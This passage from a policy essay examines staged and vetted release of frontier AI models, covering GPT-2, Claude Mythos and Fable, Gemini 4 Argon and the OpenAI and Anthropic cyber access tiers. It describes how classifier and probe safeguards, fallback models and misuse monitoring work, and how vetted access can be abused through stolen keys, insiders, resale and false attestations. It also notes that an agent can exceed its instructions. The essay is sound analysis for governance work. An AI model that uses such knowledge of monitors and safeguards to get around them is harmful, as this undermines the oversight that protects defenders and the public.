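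The partner study most relevant to the release decision came from Cornell University, where researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated text on a ten-point scale. According to OpenAI's release announcement of November 2019, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The first increase in size added 0.65 points, but the second added only 0.19. Since the 774-million version was already public, this suggested that releasing the largest would make a single fake article only slightly more persuasive. The ratings didn't measure how cheaply a propagandist could produce thousands of such articles.

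Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three types: curious amateurs, people with the programming skill to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They found some discussion of misuse among the first two types but no working code and few explicit plans. They could not observe the third type in the same way, and they knew several governments had experimented with language models. The finding of minimal misuse therefore applies mostly to people who discuss their plans in public.

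The early releases also gave evidence of benefits. Programmers used GPT-2 in a tool that completes code, and Grammarly published work on using the model to correct grammar. The smaller versions were enough to show that people wanted the technology and how they would use it, which reviewers in a purely internal review would have had to guess.

Outsiders replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, two students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, partly to show that it was feasible, more than two months before OpenAI released its model of that size. *Wired* estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

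Accusations of hype began with the announcement of GPT-2. Press reports described the model as too dangerous to release, and the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Critics objected that GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward and that withholding it made it harder for researchers to check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI's own monitoring gives the critics some support. Talk of misuse on the forums it monitored had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier interest to media coverage of the launch.

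By November OpenAI had concluded that it could publish the largest version. It cited minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits it had seen and what it had learned from its partners. It also accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the model.

The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay prevented it, or that GPT-2 was never very useful to propagandists. The second seems more likely, since no great wave of GPT-2 propaganda was found after November either. But OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, and a cautious decision can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. The delay's drawbacks were also modest. Researchers waited up to nine months for the largest version, and at least two groups worked on rebuilding a model that already existed.

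The release influenced other developers. Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, was also released in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. It is hard to determine whether staged release reduced harm, but it gave developers an option between publishing a model immediately and keeping it secret permanently.

### When waiting is worth the cost

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a similar decision for new technologies in general. They model an economy where many industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. Nobody knows at first whether it can cause a disaster. A disaster would damage the industries that have switched, and some of them couldn't switch back. The longer the technology is in use without a disaster, the safer it appears. In the model,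 the best plan is to let a few industries adopt it first and add others at an increasing pace.

In the economic model, if a technology's possible damage grows in proportion to its productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This contradicts the common argument that a technology with large benefits needs a quick release. Private firms adopt too early when they don't bear all the damage themselves, and a rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough to correct this. For AI, these results would favour releasing a model for translation well before releasing it for work on power station software.

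Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) consider something closer to a staged release in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, where testing can reveal a system's side effects on society before full release. They find that neither mandatory tests alone nor a regulator's approval leads to the best outcome for society. If tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with legal liability for harm comes close, even when the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. A company that runs its own staged release does the testing but isn't necessarily liable for harm, so it may still build something riskier than it would if it had to pay for the consequences.

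Both papers treat uncertainty as something that evidence can reduce. The previous section's example of six months' vetting went further and assumed that the developer would certainly learn the truth. A more general condition allows for an early stage that may reveal nothing. Waiting in order to learn is worthwhile when

*chance the model is dangerous × chance the early stage reveals it × harm avoided by then changing course > benefit lost by waiting.*

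Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous enough to cause 300 units of harm, and that a six-month wait deprives honest users of 12 units of benefit (all these numbers are invented). If the early stage has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, waiting prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 units of harm on average, which is more than the lost benefit. If the early users are so few or so well behaved that the chance is only 20%, waiting prevents 6 units and isn't worth it. Waiting also isn't worth it if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime and the developer can then prevent only 100 of the 300 units, because even a 50% chance of revealing the danger would prevent only 5 units on average.

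Giving defenders time to prepare can justify delaying a release, even if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. If a model would cause 80 units of harm on release, and defenders can prevent 4 of them with each month of preparation, a six-month delay prevents 24. But the benefit depends on how quickly defenders can work, and a longer wait helps very little once they have more warnings than they can handle.

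### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by audience. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, stated that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside reviewers later debated this assessment. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. Eleven companies and nonprofits, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined as launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

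The model's early discoveries show why a head start could be valuable. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. If a model can find flaws that experts have missed for decades, an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit any that haven't been fixed first.

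The partners were a poor source of information about misuse, since a bank scanning its own code doesn't show how a criminal would try to get past a filter. Anthropic planned to learn about that separately by testing new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. This is a sensible way to learn about misuse while still gaining time, as long as the weaker model attracts the same kinds of attack.

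An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

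In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, one week later and 63 days after the first announcement, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class whose safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A week is too short to build and test such safeguards from scratch, so either Anthropic had understated its progress or Fable 5 met a lower standard than the one Anthropic had described a week earlier.

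The timing also gave the June partners a head start of at most seven days before the public could use a filtered model of the same class. After that, their main advantage was access with fewer restrictions, which is useful for security work but doesn't depend on a delay.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. First, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. The maintainers then have to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and publish it. Mythos Preview made the first step much faster, but many of the maintainers who do the later work are volunteers.

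Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
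| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and released about three fixes. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. This estimate is rough because some reports were only days old in November, and others will turn out to be mistaken or too minor to fix. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unfiltered findings.

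Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported worse results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and 15 new fixes since early September.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference between 217 and 629. Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind its dashboard, marks 217 findings as "fixed". The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, so it is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Dividing fixes by all 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, because most of those findings are unchecked and have not been reported to them. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws. But even by the larger count, seven out of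 eight reported flaws have no patch.

These figures leave out an important part of the project, because the ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Those companies control the code and employ people to fix it, so they probably made better use of the head start than volunteers did. Outsiders can't check this, because the public has a count of the serious flaws that partners found but not of how many they repaired.

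Mistaken reports also slow repair, because maintainers spend time on them that they could spend fixing real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total, and the confirmed findings include real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

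Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) likewise reports that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Its new service scans projects for free if they ask to join. Garrity objects that this moves the work of checking onto maintainers. Projects with enough staff may still benefit from early, unfiltered reports, and they can choose whether to join, but a project with one tired volunteer gets little from a longer list of possible flaws.

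Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it with evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This example is small and self-reported, and the flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that a defender with limited time gains more from a few well-documented reports than from many unchecked ones. Anthropic initially budgeted far more for use of the model (up to $100 million in credits) than for donations to open-source security organisations ($4 million). Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but the credits don't pay maintainers to review those patches.

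VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could equally reflect a successful head start, in which maintainers fixed the most useful flaws before attackers learned of them. It also excludes flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret.

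The ledger now lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September, which is more worrying for a strategy based on delay. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic updating the list in batches, but the duplicates mean that several people can find the same flaw independently, so keeping a report secret doesn't stop an attacker from finding it too. Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed, then target anyone who hasn't installed the update.

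### How long does the head start last?

The time gained from a restricted release ends when people outside the vetted group get a comparable model. This can happen when the developer or a rival opens access, or when someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Open weights matter most because their publisher can't restrict access to them afterwards.

The latest estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ by subject. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The cybersecurity estimate is the better one for planning a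 head start for network defenders, since a model can be good at general tasks without being equally good at finding security flaws.

If the cybersecurity gap also applies to Mythos Preview, open models of similar ability would arrive between early October and early November 2026, counting from the announcement on 7 April. Counting from the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June, they would arrive between early December and early January. The later range may be more realistic, because other developers can train on the answers of a public model but not on those of a model they can't use. Together, the two ranges put open models roughly six to nine months behind the first announcement. These dates could be wrong by months, because a model unusually far ahead of its time would take longer to match, and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real attacks.

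According to the November dashboard, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported open-source flaws nearly seven months after the launch. Waiting another three months at the same pace would add about 300 fixes, but the number of reports would probably grow by more. Funding maintainers, or helping them write and test patches, would do more good than an extra month of restricted access.

One rival with a closed model caught up less than five months after Glasswing began. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed its Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. OpenAI is only one of the many companies Anthropic had in mind, and it could put safeguards on a model it hosts. Still, a developer shouldn't plan on defenders having as much time as the slow end of its own forecast suggests.

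### Gemini 4 Argon

Google used a much shorter delay. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were selected security teams in its Fairwind Program, which gives defenders such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models. The model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google gave no date for wider access beyond "soon" (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and planned to expand it once satisfied that the model was robust enough.

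That took 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so Argon is no longer a withheld model. Google described it as "available for everyone", but in the Gemini app it went to paying Pro and Ultra subscribers (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026).

Thirteen days may be enough for experts to test a model's safeguards and for Google to correct an obvious failure, but it is far too little time for a hospital to learn of a flaw, wait for the supplier's patch, test it on medical equipment and install it. The first stage could have given most defenders only a small head start, unless they had already done much of the work with earlier models. Google had been offering Fairwind members a specialised security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments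 and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners in the programme.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also began with a limited preview, at the US government's request. The wait before wider access was nine months for GPT-2's largest version, 63 days for Mythos-class abilities and 13 days for Argon, even though the later models can do far more damage. Competition is a likely reason, since a company that keeps its best model from paying customers loses business to rivals. If a stage is meant to give defenders a head start, an advance test of the kind discussed in the previous section could require them to have patched a set share of critical flaws before access opens. Without such a test, customers and defenders can only guess whether a stage ended because the risk had fallen or because the product was ready to sell.

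## How can access be limited to people likely to use it well?

Before sending out a model's weights or loosening the safeguards on a model it hosts, a developer can check who applicants are, whom they work for and what they plan to do. Approving the wrong person is much more serious when they receive the weights, because the developer can't take the weights back. If it hosts the model, it can close the person's account.

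### Release by request

Besides the labour of reading applications, release by request has a further weakness, which Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 exposed.

LLaMA was a family of four language models with roughly 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code for running them but gave out the weights case by case, under a non-commercial licence. The same groups were eligible as for its OPT models a year earlier, but many other people also wanted LLaMA. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and it was cheap enough for hobbyists to run.

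On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, a link to a full copy of the weights appeared on the online forum 4chan. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies, and it did. Two weeks later, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a script that downloaded the leaked model. GitHub complied the next day. These requests removed some convenient links but did not affect the copies people already had. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

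A single recipient can leak a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the file on. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better vetting halves each person's chance, the total is still about 39%. Each approval helps another researcher but also makes a leak more likely. Release by request is therefore reasonable when the developer could tolerate the model becoming public, but it is a poor way to protect a model whose leak would be dangerous.

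### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

With vetted hosted access, the developer keeps the model file and gives approved users a model that refuses fewer of their requests. OpenAI runs a programme like this for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, described three levels of access.

At the default level, anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. At the second, OpenAI loosened its safety classifiers for defenders it had vetted so they could analyse malicious software or check that a patch worked. The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered in a limited preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. It was meant for authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, and it came with stronger verification and tighter account controls. OpenAI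 had trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

Applicants may have to verify their identity and describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion probably favours a company with thousands of customers over a volunteer with equally good intentions. Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model.

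OpenAI published two examples of how answers differ by level of access. In one, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. A defender would use this to confirm that a repair works. The default model refuses, or offers safer help such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the demonstration and tests it. In the other, the user asks the model to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help the user check systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tests it on a local practice copy.

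The request to attack a live system, as OpenAI published it, names a target but contains no evidence that the user has permission. The answer depended on the user's level of access. This saves professional testers from having to prove their permission repeatedly, but a mistake in vetting affects every later request. OpenAI accepts that wider access requires more confidence about who users are, which systems they target and whether their work is authorised.

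### Daybreak Blue and Red

Many defenders were still getting frequent refusals from the leading companies' models that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two new tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the security filters around general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but these models can still refuse some requests because OpenAI trained them to. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work.

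OpenAI tested how often each version would answer advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

So approval for Blue barely changes how the model handles the riskiest work, which limits the damage if OpenAI approves the wrong person. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, but it shows how much time a specialist can lose when a model refuses.

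Vetting also takes time, and a hospital under attack can't wait for someone to review its application. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said Blue closed a gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models during their security incident. Providers should encourage organisations such as hospitals to get approval in advance, even if they have no immediate use for the access.

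OpenAI has since tightened the rules for individuals, who now need a paid plan, stricter sign-in settings and a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves to the genuine website that its owner is present, so someone who steals a password through a fake sign-in page still can't get in. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for these requirements, but later gave existing users until 1 October. It rejects applicants whose identity check shows they are under 18.

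A user can lose access by switching off the security settings, removing the only qualifying key or leaving the eligible plan. A user who corrects the problem must still pass another review to regain access. OpenAI also monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and makes users legally confirm that their work is authorised.

The number of access levels has grown with the models' abilities. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but Astra's standard safeguards still apply to them and are reduced only for Red users. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and the organisation must send its requests from an approved internet address.

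### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic reorganised its *Cyber Verification Program* into three tiers, which reduce the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by different amounts. It is moving the members of Project Glasswing, its earlier restricted release, into the highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
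| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks and writing the tools for them | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

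Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A security-testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with suitable certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

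These criteria come close to what Kembery and Reed asked for, since an outsider can tell roughly whether a firm would qualify. OpenAI's criterion about strengthening the "ecosystem" is much harder to check. Anthropic can still reject a firm that meets its requirements.

By default, members must let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, and people can review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that make a service unavailable. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the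 rest of the application.

### Access for biology

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the model of that name to vetted organisations through two programmes, one for security work and one for the life sciences. Approval for security work doesn't change Anthropic's biology safeguards, and scientists apply separately through the Life Sciences Verification Program. This separation makes sense because someone who can be trusted to test a bank's network doesn't necessarily need help with biological viruses. By default, Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

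OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms for access to its general-purpose models. Its most capable biology models require a separate application. The applicant must belong to an organisation, have authority to apply on its behalf, and propose research that fits its mission. The organisation can use the model only for the purposes it listed, such as vaccine development or public-health work. The terms also cover background checks where appropriate, channels for reporting misconduct, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

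*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a three-tier system for specialised biology models, based on how banks check customers. Banks verify customers' identity when they open an account and then watch for suspicious transactions. In the first tier, a researcher's institution vouches for their identity and takes responsibility for them. The second tier screens the model's outputs, and the third looks for suspicious patterns in the researcher's behaviour over time.

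A scheme that limits access to trusted users needs both identity checks and monitoring. A verified scientist could make a hundred requests that each look harmless but together amount to a dangerous project, and an identity check at the start can't detect this. If a provider notices such a pattern but doesn't know who the user is, it has nobody to question or hold responsible. Research institutions already vet staff through hiring, training and safety reviews, so a scheme that relies on this vetting would add little bureaucracy for their scientists. But it would depend on the quality of the vetting, and scientists outside such institutions would need another way to get access. The scheme also works only for hosted models.

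### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

A thief gains more from a vetted account than from an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer requests. Physical security keys are a strong defence against stolen passwords, but they don't help once an attacker controls a computer where the user is signed in. Software that calls a model often identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most, which is still plenty of time for an automated attack. Anthropic will improve on this from 15 December 2026, when it stops accepting long-lived keys in this tier.

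Some of the safeguards depend on customers telling the truth. Anthropic asks organisations applying for Red Team Access to attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use, whereas OpenAI's system checks electronically that an individual's security key is of an acceptable type. If Anthropic finds out that an organisation's statement was false, it has a reason to end access, but the harm may already have happened.

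Verifying an organisation also reveals little about each employee. On Anthropic's Team plan for smaller groups, Defense Access applies to every user, so a customer can't restrict it to its security staff. The rules for Red Team Access suit the risk better because they cap the number of users and limit access to people on the team named in the application. Even so, a trusted employee who later becomes resentful or takes a bribe has already passed the checks.

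If a vetted customer resells access, people who haven't been vetted can use the model. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling access or building it into products for others. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a member offers to clients, and it may remove members who offer unapproved services. These rules can be hard to enforce because a customer who forwards other people's requests may look like one who uses the model heavily.

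A provider can offer a model's finished results without giving customers access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. This could help many organisations that would never pass vetting for direct access. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who submits somebody else's code, so the provider still has to check that customers scan only code they own.

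Vetting users doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. A trustworthy customer could still damage someone else's network if their AI agent is badly isolated. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards increases the risk of the model misbehaving as well as the risk of misuse. It advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. Goller similarly argues that customers need controls in their own systems to limit what an agent can reach.

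### Credentials don't reveal intent

A passport shows who an applicant is and a certificate shows that they passed an exam, but neither shows how they will use the model. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them intend harm. The provider rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones (these figures are invented). It then refuses 16 malicious people and 499 honest ones, or about 31 honest applicants for each malicious one. It approves 9,481 honest people and 4 malicious ones.

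That trade-off could be worthwhile if the model can cause a disaster and the honest applicants have decent alternatives, but not if the model is just a slightly better coding assistant. The calculation also ignores differences among malicious applicants, and the four who get through are probably not typical. A well-funded group can register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, while an amateur with a grudge probably can't. Vetting should therefore stop opportunists more reliably than it stops the groups able to do the most damage.

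Monitoring has to catch the remaining misuse, which is difficult in security work because an authorised test and a crime can involve the same steps. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, and a provider usually can't see that in the request. Customers could register the systems they are allowed to test, so that the provider could investigate if a hospital's account suddenly attacks a bank. OpenAI mentions this kind of limit, which it calls "approved-use scoping", among the improvements that would allow wider access. The approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber restrict where requests come from but don't show whom the customer is attacking.

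### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can apply to both companies, but may get less access than organisations. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, so someone who writes attack tools for legitimate research must apply through an organisation to get the tier designed for that work. A one-person testing firm can't get that tier either unless it has an accreditation or similar proof, because the alternative route requires two certified testers. In August OpenAI offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals and organisations, although its later help page describes eligibility for Red in terms of organisations.

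Approval can come quickly for someone with the right record. AppSec Santa (2026) published a first-person account by a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. One case doesn't show how applicants without a public reputation fare, and rejected applicants have less reason to write about their experience.

Maintainers of small open-source projects may have important code to protect but no security budget, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes both require individuals to have a paid plan. To help, OpenAI gives selected maintainers of critical projects credits and conditional access to a tool that finds and repairs flaws. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These schemes reduce costs for the projects they select, but a small project that nobody has identified as critical will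 probably miss out.

Location can exclude people regardless of their skill or honesty. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve applicants where it is unavailable. In the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that others could divert the model's abilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government.

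These worries are legitimate, because a company can't keep a promise to use a model only for defence if its government can order it to hand over access. But a hospital in an excluded country runs much of the same software as one in the United States, and attackers can target it whether or not its government is on an approved list. Offering finished patches in those countries would be a reasonable compromise, since it would protect the hospital without giving anyone there direct access to the model.

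Scientists face similar barriers. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but the program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A scientist at a small college may do the same work as one at a large institute but have no such agreement.

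Both companies reply that most people don't need special access. Anthropic says its general models can review code and fix known problems, and OpenAI expects access to broaden as verification improves. Anthropic's answer is convincing for ordinary programmers, but it offers little help to a specialist who applied because the general model blocked their work.

The companies also decide who gets an advantage over competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in an industry where success used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm that waits months for approval could lose clients to one that got in early. Applicants have little protection against a bad decision. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a verification result or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI found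 a technical error in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing they would regain it. People who have done nothing wrong should at least have their cases reviewed before they lose access.

### The cost to privacy

Identity checks require people to hand over documents that criminals would like to steal. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, an outside company, Persona, handles the photo IDs and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic has said it will not train its models on this data, but the data could still be exposed in a breach. Some honest researchers also have good reasons to keep their legal names private, for example if they study criminal groups or live under a hostile government.

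Storing conversations for monitoring creates a security risk, because a security team's conversations with a model may describe flaws that its employer has not yet fixed. Thirty days of stored conversations could show an attacker how to break in. Anthropic lets some organisations that already have an exemption from data retention keep it. It is also developing a system that would run its automated monitoring on data stored in infrastructure the customer controls. This would suit sensitive work better, but in early December 2026 it was not yet generally available, and the existing exemptions don't help new applicants.

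### No figures on results

OpenAI and Anthropic explain their rules in detail, but their programme pages give no totals for applications, approvals or refusals, and no breakdown by country or size of organisation. Anthropic's only indication of application numbers is its remark that high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Neither company's pages show how many vetted accounts it has closed for misuse, or how many honest users it has cut off by mistake.

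Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many honest people vetting excludes for each malicious one it stops. OpenAI's completion rates show that Red users get far more help, which is evidence of benefit if those users are honest. The rates don't show whether the checks selected the right people. The companies could publish approval rates by region and type of applicant, typical waiting times, and rates of confirmed misuse for vetted and for ordinary accounts. These totals wouldn't show an attacker how to pass the checks.

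## Can a model be open to all while its dangerous uses are blocked?

A developer that hosts a model can open it to everyone and block particular uses if its filters detect those uses when they occur. The filters will also block many harmless requests, because dangerous requests are rare and often resemble legitimate work. Professionals in the riskiest fields, such as virology and computer security, lose the most. Anthropic has released its most capable models this way since June 2026, and it has published much more about the harmless requests it blocks than about the harmful ones it misses.

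### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the security organisations in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 launched without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones.

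This arrangement gives each audience different permissions without the expense of training several models, but it works only with hosted access.

When the classifiers flag a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead, which is called fallback. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet therefore gets the full ability of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anthropic kept this design for Fable 5.1 in September and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for Fable 5.2 in November.

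### What happens to a request

If a programmer asks Fable to explain a crash in an old program and attaches the code, a line in that file can cause a block even if the programmer didn't write it. This is because the safety check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains.

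For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check. A "probe" examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then reads the flagged conversations. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks generated by other AI systems, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

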